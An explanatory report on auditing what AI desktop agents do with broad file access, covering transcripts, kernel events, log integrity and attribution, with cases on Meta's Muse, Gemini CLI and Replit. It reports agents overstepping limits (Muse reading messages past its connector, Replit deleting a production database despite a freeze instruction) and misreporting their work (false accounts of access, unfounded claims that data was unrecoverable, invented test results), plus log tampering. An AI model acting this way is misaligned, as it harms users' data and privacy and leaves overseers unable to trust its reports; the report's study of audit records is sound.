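# Trusting AI agents with broad file access: what an organisation can know about what they did

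## What a desktop agent can reach and what records it leaves

A desktop agent is an AI system that works on a person's computer, reading and writing files and running programs for them. The best-known ones, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, began as programming tools. Newer products also handle documents, spreadsheets and messages. *Apple to tighten Mac data controls against AI agents and third-party apps* (Lung, 2026, Bloomberg) reports that more than 35 million people use OpenAI's agent tools, up from 10 million in July. It also reports that such agents often need broad access to personal files and apps to work as intended.

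An organisation that gives an agent broad file access may later have to say whether the agent opened a salary file, or whether the agent or a colleague deleted a missing folder. The answers depend on whatever records the agent, the computer and the vendor kept, and those records differ greatly in what they contain and in what or who writes them.

### How an agent acts on a computer

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The language model in the loop takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file itself. A second piece of software, the harness, does that and connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the machine it runs on.

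The harness begins a round of the loop by sending the model a list of messages: standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request. If the model needs something from the computer, its reply includes a tool call, a structured request such as "read this file" or "run this command" with the path or command filled in. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the list and sends the longer list back to the model. The rounds continue until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches its step limit. The harness then shows the user some of the list. How much it shows depends on the product and its settings, as Pirch and colleagues point out, so a user may see a closing message but none of the tool calls behind it.

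A tool call reaches the disk through the operating system. A program must request any file from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks the program's permissions before opening the file or denying access. On Unix-like systems, nearly every attempt to read stored data uses a single kind of request, the "read" system call (memory mapping is the exception). This makes the kernel a natural place to record an agent's actions, whichever program the agent uses.

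The model behind a desktop agent usually runs on another computer. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which a harness on a company laptop runs commands there while prompts, retrieved context and tool results may go to the model provider. An agent that reads a contract with its file-reading tool therefore sends the contract's text to the provider as a normal part of its work.

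### Whose permissions the agent has

Operating systems attach permissions to accounts. When a person starts a program, it runs under that person's account, and so does any program it starts. In an ordinary permission check, the kernel does not distinguish between a request that began in a model's reply and one that began with a mouse click. Unless the organisation sets up a separate account for the agent or limits it in some other way, the agent has all of its user's permissions.

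The software company makandra's *Claude Code Sandbox* says that Claude Code runs commands "as your user" by default. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff that a shell command can therefore reach protected university data or authentication keys on the same computer, since the product comes with no file restrictions configured.

How much a desktop agent can reach depends on what the account it uses can open. If the agent has access to one folder, even the worst outcome is limited to the files in that folder. Access to the whole home directory covers everything the person has saved there, as well as things few people think of as files, such as browser profiles, the keys to other servers and the settings of other programs. macOS restricts access to parts of the home directory. According to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, an app needs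 the user's consent before it opens files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop or iCloud Drive, or on network volumes.

Full Disk Access, a permission that the user switches on for an app in System Settings, removes those restrictions. It gives the app access to data from Mail, Messages and Safari, as well as Time Machine backups and some administrative settings, according to *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* (Shivam, 2026). Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* quotes a warning in a recent test version of macOS that such an app can "Read, Change, Delete and Export all your Data". Apple's new controls apply only to new requests, so permissions that users gave earlier remain valid, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026).

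A harness can narrow an agent's rights with a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a program. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says that the Claude Code sandbox also covers any scripts and subprocesses that a command starts. Anthropic's documentation for the product states that the built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox, in the harness's own process, and that permission rules govern them instead. According to the University of Vermont, the most common mistake is believing that the sandbox restricts everything. An organisation told that an agent runs in a sandbox still has to ask which of the agent's tools the sandbox limits.

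### One request and five records

Suppose a folder holds 400 PDF invoices, and an employee types "sort the invoices folder". The model makes one tool call, which runs a short script. The script looks for the supplier's name in each file, creates a folder for each supplier and moves each invoice into its supplier's folder. Twenty files are scans with no readable text, and the script leaves them where they are. It then prints one line, "380 moved, 20 skipped". The harness passes that line to the model, which writes a closing message to the employee.

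| Record | Who writes it | What it holds after this task | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The agent | "I sorted your invoices by supplier", perhaps with the number 380 | The names of the files, and usually the fact that the script opened all 400 |
| Transcript | The harness | The request, one tool call with the text of the script, the printed line, the closing message | A list of the files that the script opened or moved |
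| Vendor's server log | The model provider | As much of the same exchange as the provider stores | Everything on the computer that did not come back as text |
| Operating-system events | A recorder outside the agent | The start of the script, 400 file openings and 380 moves, with paths, times and the account | The employee's request and the reason for any of it |
| File server or network log | Another machine | For a shared drive, openings and moves under the employee's account; for a local folder, only a connection to the vendor | The program behind the account, and the content of encrypted traffic |

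One tool call thus corresponds to at least 780 file operations. *Agent-Warden* (2026) presents a recorder built into the kernel to address this gap, noting that a high-level instruction can set off a series of operating-system operations that the agent's own execution record may not explicitly contain. The operating system's record has the opposite problem of including too much, because starting a script also opens program libraries and system files unrelated to the invoices. *Tether* (2026), another research system for monitoring agents, groups unmodified system directories and reports at most one read per group, because reporting one read for every system call would produce hundreds of abstract actions.

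The transcript's single entry contains the script, so a reader can work out that it would open every PDF in the folder. To turn this into a list of files, the reader would also need to know what the folder held at that moment and assume that the script ran as written. If the tool call had run a script already on the disk, the transcript would show little more than the script's name.

A list of file openings does not show what reached the model. The script opened 400 invoices, but the vendor received one line of output and none of the invoices' text. If the script had printed each invoice, the list would look the same, but all of that text would have gone into the model's context and, with a remote model, to the vendor's servers. *Tether* deals with this by following data from files into the programs that read them. When a program prints something, the system counts every file the program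 has read so far as read by the agent. This rule is cautious and would count all 400 invoices, although the printed line reveals almost nothing about any of them.

An organisation that wants a full account of what an agent did therefore has to combine several records. OpenAI suggests that logs from an access gateway can show which action the agent attempted and with what authority, logs from the computer can help establish the state of the machine at the time, and logs from the harness can often help explain the purpose. Harness logs need careful reading, because the purpose they record is often the model's own description. An ordinary computer doesn't keep a full list of file openings unless someone has set up a recorder beforehand, and nobody can create that list afterwards.

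### Why reads are harder to trace than writes

Even if every log disappears, anyone can identify the 380 moved invoices by comparing the folder with last night's backup. The same comparison would reveal a deleted invoice or a changed amount in one. It does not show who made the change, and it is unreliable if the agent could alter the backup. It can also miss a change that the agent later reversed. For this reason, Pirch and colleagues watched system events as they happened in their security tests.

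Reading a file normally changes nothing in it, so the twenty scans that the script opened and left in place look exactly as they did before. Many file systems can store the time of last access, but a later read may overwrite it, it does not identify the program, and common settings update it only occasionally. An organisation can therefore seldom tell from the file alone whether the agent read it.

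Restoring a backup does not reverse a disclosure. OpenAI's guide gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each outgoing message limits what the agent can send by that route, but it does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or prevent disclosure by another permitted route. The guide separates an agent's "reachable surface", meaning the data, actions and destinations open to it, from its "effective blast radius", meaning the harm that remains possible with controls in place. For a folder of drafts with a good backup, the effective blast radius can be small even if the reachable surface is large. For a folder of medical files, broad read access keeps both large unless something also controls where the data can go.

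Default settings tend to restrict writing more than reading, although harm from writing is easier to undo. According to a May 2026 copy of the Claude Code documentation, sandboxed commands could write to the working directory and its subdirectories, and read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. By July, Anthropic also listed a temporary directory and any directories the user adds as places where commands could write. OpenAI's Codex has a similar default, called "workspace-write", which lets the agent read files and edit those within the workspace. These defaults suit programmers, whose main fear is a damaged project and whose tools need to read system files, better than they suit an office with confidential records. Network limits can reduce the risk to such records, and Anthropic warns that without them a compromised agent could send out sensitive files such as login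 keys. Such an agent may simply have followed a prompt injection, which is text in a file or web page that it mistook for an instruction. But if the model is remote, the connection to its provider has to stay open, and whatever the agent's tools return is sent over it.

### Three questions to ask of a record

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. In any particular case, this means asking what the agent could reach, what it did, and how good the record of its actions is.

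Permissions and settings are evidence for the first question but not the second. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only the record of a run can show what it did. Proof that an agent had Full Disk Access does not prove that it read anyone's mail, though it does rule out the defence that it could not have. The third question has several parts, of which coverage, integrity and attribution matter most here.

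*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines **coverage** as the share of an agent's relevant actions that a record captures. The result depends on what counts as an action. The invoice transcript lists the one tool call but none of the 780 file operations, so its coverage is 100% if actions are tool calls and zero if they are file operations. The paper distinguishes coverage from fidelity, the share of the necessary details that the record keeps for each action. A log may show that an agent queried a database but omit both the query and the answer, so the action counts towards coverage but nobody can reconstruct it.

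Coverage is hard to establish from the agent's own log, and Zhao proves why by comparing two possible versions of the same month. In the first, the agent sent three emails, all with permission, and logged all three. In the second, it also sent a fourth without permission and left it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so any rule based only on the log must give the same verdict for both months, and "every email had permission" would be false for the second. The proof assumes that the agent and its operators may omit entries but never invent them. An auditor can distinguish the two months only by using a record that the agent and its operators do not control, such as a mail gateway's log.

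Such omissions happen without bad intent. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran several harnesses inside a sandbox that separately recorded the traffic between harness and model. One harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several at once, the harness refused the reply, asked for one call, and saved neither the reply nor the refusal. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the harness's records lacked tool calls that the model had made, either for this reason or because the harness had rejected a call's argument. The refused calls never touched a file, so the gap was harmless in itself, but the records looked complete and a reader could not tell that anything was missing. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

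**Integrity** means that nobody has altered or cut a record since it was written. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none; append-only, where nobody can delete or reorder entries; hash-chained, where each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that a later change breaks the chain; and signed, where an outsider can verify the entries without relying on the original system. Many agents are near the bottom of this scale. Pirch and colleagues found that most keep a simple text log without the protection that operating systems give their own logs. They tested four open-source agents and were able to tamper with the log files of three. They mostly used the recommended default settings and counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts. They left out coding agents such as Claude Code, whose environments they considered more tightly controlled.

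A log can pass every integrity check and still contain entries that were false when the harness wrote them. Dai and colleagues gave a harness a hash chain, then made it omit a model reply from its records in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain verified in all 28 runs. In a separate test with rules fixed in advance, comparison with the outside ledger exposed 64 of 66 altered records and raised no alarm on 84 clean ones. The model provider's stored copy of the calls matched the ledger byte for byte, which suggests that a vendor's server log can serve as a second account of the conversation, though not of what a script did on the disk.

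**Attribution** means establishing which agent, acting for which person and on which task, caused an effect. Inherited permissions make this difficult because the file server in the invoice example would log the 380 moves as the employee's. Operating-system events can help if they record which program started which. *Tether*, for instance, stores with every file change the program that made the change and the program that started it, which can connect the script to the harness. The link from the harness to a particular request has to come from the transcript.

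Zhao uses an invented teaching case to show that a record can have one of these qualities without another. A firm's agent keeps a signed log of the emails with attachments that it sends outside the firm, and the signature verifies. The log lists three emails, but the mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao leaves that email "undecidable" until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the program that connected to it, shows who sent it.

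## Meta's Muse and the journalist's private messages

In September 2026 Jason Aten, a columnist for the American business magazine Inc., wrote that Muse, an AI agent made by Meta, had read his private messages without permission. Meta replied that Muse could not have read them unless he had allowed it. Much of the dispute depends on whether one switch in the settings of Aten's Mac was on when Muse read the messages, and nobody has published a record of that.

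### The notification

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September, according to Centrum.cz's Czech account of the case, *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*. A Mac app followed within days. According to Digital Trends' *Meta’s new AI agent can now get things done across your Mac*, the app works with Messages, Calendar, Notes and Mail, and lets the user choose whether to grant it Full Disk Access. It asks for confirmation before sensitive steps, such as deleting a file or sending a message, but the article doesn't mention confirmation for reading.

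Aten put Muse on his iPhone and on a Mac mini he keeps for testing agents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*. On 19 September he was texting Stephen Robles, his podcast co-host, about the new iPhones. Moments later Muse sent a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to research it. The notification also mentioned a message from his editor about a column due on Monday. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* quotes Aten as saying that he never gave Muse permission to read his messages and remembers "explicitly choosing not to".

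Aten asked Muse how it had got the information. It replied that the Mac app could see incoming notifications and had passed their contents to the iPhone app, and that it had no access to his chat history. Aten doubted that notification previews could contain so much, so he looked further. He found that Muse's message sync was on and had reached, in his words, "row 187,462 of my Messages database".

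That number is a sync position, which marks how far a program has got in a database but does not show where it started or how many messages it copied. Punto Informatico's *Agenti AI pericolosi* reported the number as more than 187,000 messages uploaded to the cloud, but Aten himself wrote that he was not sure how many messages it represented. Still, Muse had no obvious way to get the number without opening the database, so it is the best evidence that Muse read the stored messages and not just the screen.

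Aten also maintained that Full Disk Access was off and, according to Centrum.cz, that Muse did not appear in the Mac's list of apps for that permission. In a follow-up article, which the technology blogger Nick Heer quotes in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (2026), Aten wrote that he had "explicitly declined to connect Messages" but found the connection enabled when he later looked at Muse's settings. Heer takes the article to suggest that Aten turned Full Disk Access on and then off again, and that Muse could still read messages after that. Aten does not say this outright, and Heer says he is confused by the order of events.

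### How an app gets Full Disk Access

Apple introduced Full Disk Access in macOS Mojave in 2018. TidBITS's *Mojave’s New Security and Privacy Protections Face Usability Challenges* (2018) explains that when an app tries to access a user's contacts or photos, macOS asks the user for permission. Mojave added no such prompt for mail, messages and browsing history, so an app can access them only if it is on the Full Disk Access list.

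When a person picks an ordinary document in an open or save window, macOS treats the choice as a sign of intent and gives the app access to that file, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) explains. When a program searches many files by itself, the person doesn't pick each one, so the program needs standing permission.

Messages stores conversations in a single file, chat.db, inside the user's Library folder. The documentation for macos-messages, a tool that reads this file, lists the steps for granting access. The user opens System Settings, finds Full Disk Access under Privacy & Security, clicks a plus button, selects the app and makes sure its switch is on. The app must restart before the change takes effect.

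An app cannot do any of this for the user. The Mac developer Michael Tsai, in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (2026), points out that macOS gives apps no programming interface for requesting the permission, or even for checking whether they have it. Each app shows its own instructions instead. Another developer, Jeff Johnson, recorded the first run of Muse on a virtual Mac. In the passage that Tsai quotes, Johnson explains that the most an app can do is open the relevant pane of System Settings, as Muse does in the recording.

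This arrangement depends on macOS keeping its permission records out of an app's reach. According to a post quoted in Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, macOS 27 moved the user's permission database to a protected location, so an attacker with Full Disk Access can no longer alter privacy settings. The older weakness would not have helped an app get its first permission, because exploiting it required Full Disk Access.

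A program can read protected files without appearing in the list, because macOS traces each process to an app it treats as responsible and applies that app's permissions. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) gives the example of command-line tools started from Terminal, which use Terminal's access.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that setting up OpenAI's Messages plug-in for ChatGPT also requires Full Disk Access, the permission Muse asks for. OpenAI said ChatGPT reads messages only after a request that needs them. The privacy company Proton objected that the plug-in also exposes people who have never used ChatGPT, because their messages are stored on the computers of people who do.

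### Meta's reply and the outside checks

Andy Stone, Meta's vice-president of communications, answered Aten publicly on 30 September. He said that the Messages connection was optional and that the user has to grant Full Disk Access in macOS and switch on a Messages "connector" inside Muse. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs described the same two conditions. In Punto Informatico's slightly different account, Meta counted three separate permissions in the app in addition to the protections in macOS. Meta also argued that a bug in Muse could not get round those protections. According to Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*, Meta concluded that if Aten's messages had synced, he must have opted in.

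According to Centrum.cz, Singleton acknowledged that Muse had described its access wrongly and that notification banners were not the real source. Meta thus withdrew the only explanation Muse had given Aten, but did not admit any unauthorised access. Other agents have also given false accounts of their own work.

Manton Reece, who develops the blogging service Micro.blog, tested Meta's claim about macOS. In *Muse privacy and trust* (2026), he describes adding test code to his own Mac app, which, like Muse, runs outside Apple's app sandbox. The code tried to open his Messages database, and macOS blocked it. He then tried to have his app read the file by controlling another app that already had Full Disk Access, such as Terminal. macOS displayed a prompt to confirm that his app could control Terminal, and Reece thinks Aten would have noticed this prompt.

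Johnson concluded more firmly that if Muse uploaded the database, Aten had granted Full Disk Access at some point. He wrote that there is "no other plausible explanation". For Muse to read the database without that permission, macOS would need to have a zero-day vulnerability, a security flaw for which no fix exists yet. Reece's and Johnson's tests, run on their own machines, are good evidence of how macOS normally behaves, but neither man examined Aten's Mac.

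Patrick Wardle, a specialist in macOS security, questioned a different part of Meta's reply. TecnoAndroid's *macOS, Apple cambia l'Accesso completo al disco dopo il caso Muse* reports his point that an app with Full Disk Access can read any file that does not belong to the root (administrator) account. Meta's press office repeated Singleton's statement word for word when asked how Muse could be unable to read messages with a permission that lets every other app read them.

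Wardle's doubt is about the connector, which is a setting in Meta's own software. macOS enforces Full Disk Access, but once an app has that permission, macOS no longer stops it from opening the Messages database. The user then has to rely on Meta's code to follow the connector setting.

### Was the permission on?

Meta's defence relies on the argument that Muse read the Messages database, and no app can do that without Full Disk Access, so Muse must have had Full Disk Access at the time. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to deny either that Muse read the database or that reading it requires Full Disk Access.

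Aten can hardly reject the second premise, since it is his own complaint and rests on the row number he reported. Johnson states his conclusion conditionally, beginning with "if Muse uploaded" the database. In its reported replies, Meta neither denies the sync nor confirms which messages it covered.

A later Reuters investigation shows why the row number matters. According to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, which carried the report in November, Reuters worked with staff at the encrypted messaging service Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit, and asked Muse to read Signal messages on several devices. On an Apple laptop, Muse bypassed the connector and retrieved the text with the computer's accessibility and screenshot tools, using permissions it had received during setup. On an Android phone, it used its access to notifications. On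 an iPhone, the same requests failed.

The testers had asked for the messages and used Signal, so they did not reproduce what happened to Aten. But their result undermines a looser version of Meta's argument, that Muse must have had Full Disk Access because it knew the contents of the messages. An agent that can read the screen can learn what is in a conversation without opening the database. Only the sync position is evidence of access to the database itself. The result also shows that Meta's two conditions do not cover every way Muse can get the text of a message on a Mac.

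The first premise depends on macOS working as designed. Meta is right that an ordinary bug in Muse would not defeat a check made by the operating system, but the operating system can have bugs too. Such flaws have existed. Tsai's *Posts Tagged “Transparency Consent and Control (TCC)”*, an index of his posts on the permission system, includes an entry from October 2024 on ways around it. But Muse would have needed to use such a flaw, and an app is unlikely to do that by accident. Reece's test also rules out the simplest route, at least on his machine. A forgotten or misunderstood permission is a much more likely explanation than an unknown flaw in macOS.

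The argument is weaker on timing. Heer suspects that Aten turned the permission on and off. According to the macos-messages documentation, a new permission takes effect only after the app restarts. If withdrawing permission works the same way, Muse could have kept reading messages after the permission was withdrawn, until the app restarted. Heer thought continued access would point to a possible security problem in macOS, but such a delay would be enough to explain it. Messages Muse had already sent to Meta's servers would also have stayed there, but those copies cannot explain the 19 September notification, because that conversation was only moments old.

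Aten also checked the list after Muse had read the file, not at the time. He may be right that Muse was absent when he looked, and Meta may be right that the permission was on earlier. Muse could also have used the permission of another app that macOS treated as responsible for Muse, although nobody has reported evidence of this.

Aten's memory fits either account. He recalls refusing access to his messages, calendar and other personal information. Full Disk Access is in a different place, and its name mentions neither messages nor reading. A person could honestly remember refusing those requests but forget turning on Full Disk Access, or turn it on without understanding what it covered. Tsai thinks that something like this happened. The blogger John Gruber suggests in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (2026) that many people agree to every request on a Mac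 because no permission on an iPhone lets an outside app read their iMessages, and they assume that Apple still protects them. Aten writes about technology for a living, which makes this explanation less likely in his case but does not rule it out.

Aten says he declined the connector and later found it on, which none of this explains. Either he switched it on himself at some point, or Muse's software did so against his choice. An ordinary bug could cause the second, because the setting belongs to Meta's own program and macOS does not guard it. The design of macOS makes it very likely that Muse had Full Disk Access at some time, but it does not support the further claim that Aten agreed to let Muse read his messages, and "he must have opted in" conflates the two.

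### The records that could have settled it

| Open question | Record that would answer it | What is public instead |
|---|---|---|
| When was Full Disk Access on, and for which app? | A dated history of permission changes | Aten's later look at the list |
| Which program opened the Messages database, and when? | File-open events from the operating system | The sync position that Aten found |
| Who switched on the Messages connector? | A log of changes to Muse's settings | Aten's memory, and the setting as he found it |
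| Which messages reached Meta? | Meta's record of what the Mac app uploaded | Nothing |

The Full Disk Access list shows only the current settings. A dated history of changes exists only if a separate program was recording them at the time. Security software can do this because Apple added permission events in macOS 15.4 to Endpoint Security, the interface that reports system activity to such software (Tsai's index lists a March 2025 post on this). A record of which files were opened also requires a program that was already running. Nobody has reported that Aten's Mac mini kept either record, and Reece concluded that it is "really hard to go back in time" and find out what went wrong.

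The other two records would be Meta's. According to Techlicious, Meta promised at Muse's launch a full audit trail of what the agent did and a system called Sentinel that reviews every internet request before it goes out. Neither Meta's published replies nor the press accounts of the dispute cite any entry from this trail. The trail might not have been enough anyway, because it could leave out a background sync, which the Mac app may carry out without any decision by the model. Meta would also have been supplying evidence in its own dispute, and Zhao's proof shows that readers cannot tell from a log what its keeper left out. Even so, a dated entry for the connector would have been far better evidence than a general statement about what Muse can do.

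Meta's own employees have reported similar trouble in internal posts that Reuters reviewed. One wrote that Muse had sent him two bank balances, although he had never connected a bank account. Meta attributed many such messages to hallucination, the tendency of AI models to make things up. Reuters could not establish whether Muse was exposing other people's balances or inventing them.

Tsai makes the same complaint about Full Disk Access in general. A user who grants it cannot see what the app then does. If an app asked for the permission in order to read his mail and then went through his Time Machine backup, he writes, "how would I know?"

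### Apple's new controls and the developers' objections

Apple announced on 2 October that it would tighten Full Disk Access. It described the permission as a way for backup apps to work properly and warned that some developers were using it in ways that exposed people's data without their full understanding. Granting it would require "very explicit user action". Apple gave no date or details and named no company. Gruber and Heer both took the announcement as a response to Muse, which the timing makes likely.

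Mac developers and writers objected that backup is only one of the permission's many uses. Heer has given it to disk utilities, the design program Sketch and Terminal. All but one of Tsai's apps use it, including SpamSieve, a mail filter that needs access to mail but not to messages or browsing history. macOS gave him no way to request access to mail alone. Ben Lovejoy of the news site 9to5Mac feared a repeat of macOS Sequoia, in which Apple made users confirm screen-recording permissions every week. Heer also worried that stricter rules would put rival agents at a disadvantage, because Apple's own assistant, Siri, has access to apps unless the user excludes them. He did not think this was Apple's motive.

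Tsai mainly objected that a more frightening warning deters people without protecting them. Someone who installs Muse probably wants it to read some of their mail or messages, but they could only share everything or nothing. Gruber also worried about losing a useful tool, but he saw Apple's side. He estimates that there are about 150 million Mac users and thinks most of them cannot judge what Full Disk Access means.

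Apple released a test version of the new controls on 16 November, in the second beta of macOS 27.3. International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* reports that the new approval screen for Full Disk Access explains which protections the app will bypass and encourages users to grant access to specific folders instead of the whole Mac. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) describes how Apple also split a separate permission, for controlling other apps, into two: Accessibility, for assistive technology, and System and App Protection Override, for automation. Users can limit the second to particular apps, for instance Mail but not Messages. Reuters reported that the change effectively closed the route Muse had used to read Signal messages on a Mac.

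Users can also make an app ask each time it needs access, and a new indicator appears in the menu bar while one app controls another. Help Net Security reports that some early testers have complained that they cannot dismiss the indicator. Developers of backup and assistive apps can apply for exemptions that preserve the old behaviour. The German site ifun.de reports in *macOS 27.3* that users can switch off the new warnings with Terminal commands, but they lose some of the new controls.

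These changes address part of Tsai's complaint that the permission was all or nothing, but they do less to address his complaint about visibility. The indicator shows that one app is currently controlling another, but none of the published descriptions mentions a list of the files an app has read. Users who had chosen to be prompted at each access could at least remember the prompts.

Meta maintains the position its spokesman Daniel Roberts gave Reuters in November, that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. International Business Times Australia expects the public release of macOS 27.3 in December. Even after that release, Muse will keep Full Disk Access on any Mac where it already has it until the owner changes the setting.

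## Gemini CLI's lost files and agents' accounts of their own work

Muse told Jason Aten that it had learned about his messages from notifications, and Meta later acknowledged that this was wrong. An earlier case, in which a user of Google's Gemini CLI lost a folder of files, shows more clearly how an agent comes to misreport its own work.

### The request and the commands

Gemini CLI is a coding agent that people use in a terminal window. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, was trying it out alongside Claude Code. He is not a developer and called himself a "curious PM" (product manager), according to Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025). He published an account of what happened and filed a public bug report, issue 4586, on the code-hosting site GitHub. The report includes what the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly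 Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* calls a "purported record" of the whole session. The word "purported" is reasonable because Gupta supplied the text himself.

Gupta asked the agent to rename its working folder and move the files in that folder to "anuraag_xyz project". The sequence below comes from WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) and a Hacker News discussion, copied on frontpage, in which readers quote the write-up and the session.

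1. The agent tried to rename the folder and failed. It correctly explained that it could not rename a folder it was inside, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
2. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder, to make "anuraag_xyz project" next to the current folder. Gupta believes that this command failed. The agent continued as if the folder existed.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The asterisk stands for all the files in the current folder, and the two dots stand for the parent folder, one level up. Subfolders stayed where they were, so the agent tried to move them separately.
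4. Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo its changes. The agent searched for the files without success and then wrote, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically."

### How three files can become one

Gupta's explanation depends on how the Windows `move` command treats its target. If the target is an existing folder, the command puts the file in it; otherwise, it renames the file to the target's name, as tldr's reference page *move* explains.

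Suppose an agent moves a.txt, b.txt and c.txt one at a time from a folder to `..\project`, and that Windows overwrites existing files without asking.

| Command | If the folder `project` exists | If nothing called `project` exists |
|---|---|---|
| `move a.txt ..\project` | The folder holds a.txt | a.txt becomes a file named `project` |
| `move b.txt ..\project` | The folder holds a.txt and b.txt | b.txt takes over the name `project`, and the contents of a.txt are gone |
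| `move c.txt ..\project` | The folder holds all three files | c.txt takes over the name, and only its contents survive |

The original folder ends up empty in both cases. Windows also prints the same message, "1 file(s) moved", after every command in the table. An agent that reads only these messages cannot tell whether it has moved all three files safely or destroyed two of them.

A backslash at the end of the target would have prevented this, because Windows then accepts only a folder as the target. When a Hacker News commenter tried this with a missing folder, Windows moved nothing and reported that it could not find the path.

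### What the session does and does not establish

Gupta warned readers that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows command line works and that he had written his analysis with the help of AI. WinBuzzer nevertheless presented the overwriting as fact. The AI Incident Database added "allegedly", and its entry lists only one press report, WinBuzzer's.

Several commenters doubted the explanation. Gupta's write-up blames a command that moved all the files at once, whereas the example above moves them separately. One wrote that Windows rejects such a command when the target does not exist, with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another wrote that Windows creates the missing folder and puts the files in it. These accounts conflict, but in both, no file would overwrite another.

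According to Microsoft, `move` prompts for confirmation before it overwrites a file, unless it runs from a batch script, a file containing a list of commands. One commenter suggested that the agent might run its commands through such a script, in which case there would have been no prompt. It is also unclear which command ran. The bug report describes the session as a PowerShell conversation, and in PowerShell, the newer of the two Windows command lines, `move` is another name for a separate command, `Move-Item`. But a harness started from PowerShell can still send its commands to the older Command Prompt.

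The strongest objection is that at least one file should have survived. If the files overwrote each other, the last one should still be in the parent folder under the name "anuraag_xyz project". Gupta's analysis placed it in the original folder, but another commenter thought this was a slip, since the two dots in the path point to the parent. A commenter who had read the session's output found no such file. If Windows instead created the folder, the files should be inside it, undamaged, but Gupta could not find the folder.

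It is fairly well established that the agent ran these commands and treated them as successful, and that afterwards neither it nor Gupta could find the files. The failure of `mkdir` is an inference. The agent wrote only that the command "likely failed silently", and one commenter wondered whether the harness had blocked it because the parent folder was outside the project. The claim that files were overwritten is also an inference, and it depends on `mkdir` having failed. Records of operating-system events would probably have settled both questions.

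### Why the agent's account was wrong

All of this could have happened without intent to deceive. The model could not see the disk, only its own text and whatever output the harness returned. After planning to create a folder and sending the command, it wrote its next command as if the folder existed. When it treated the move as successful, it was describing the result it expected. According to WinBuzzer, Gupta similarly concluded that the agent never checked that `mkdir` had worked.

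The harness can also introduce errors. A Hacker News commenter who uses several coding agents had seen some that could not detect whether a terminal command had failed, and others that received only a useless fragment of a command's output. He had also encountered a bug where an editor failed to send the model a file he had selected. In any of these situations, a model may accurately summarise what it received and still be wrong about the state of the computer.

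The agent's later admission was no better founded than its earlier confidence. It wrote that its commands had "sent your files to an unknown location" and that it could not search outside the project folder. It then called the loss "irreversible", but it had no basis for saying so, because it did not know where the files were and could not look for them. Its explanation also differs from Gupta's, which is that the files had overwritten one another. The reply's remorseful tone made it read like a confession, and WinBuzzer's headline called it one, but it was not evidence of what had happened on the disk.

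### Replit's agent and the rollback

A false claim that data can't be recovered can do more damage than it did in Gupta's test folder. Also in July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live production database of Jason Lemkin's company. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, had been building software by giving the agent instructions in ordinary language.

Some of what the agent told Lemkin was true. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* quotes its admission that it had broken an instruction to make no more changes without explicit permission. The agent also said that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, was impossible, and Hackaday reported that Replit had no rollback features and that "Everything was lost". The agent's claim was false, and Lemkin eventually got his data back.

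If Lemkin had relied on the agent's answer, he might have given up on data he could still restore. An agent may be able to report which command it ran, but it often has no access to the systems that hold the backups. After a loss, an organisation should ask whoever runs the storage whether the data can be recovered, and try to restore it before accepting that it is gone.

WinBuzzer reports that Replit's agent had also invented data and given false accounts of its tests. Replit's chief executive said the deletion "should never be possible", and the company promised better safeguards.

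### Checking the disk after each change

Gupta proposed a read-after-write check, in which the agent looks at the disk after each change and compares the result with the intended change. dev.ua's *I have completely and catastrophically failed you* gives `dir` and `ls`, which list a folder's contents, as examples of commands the agent could use for this check.

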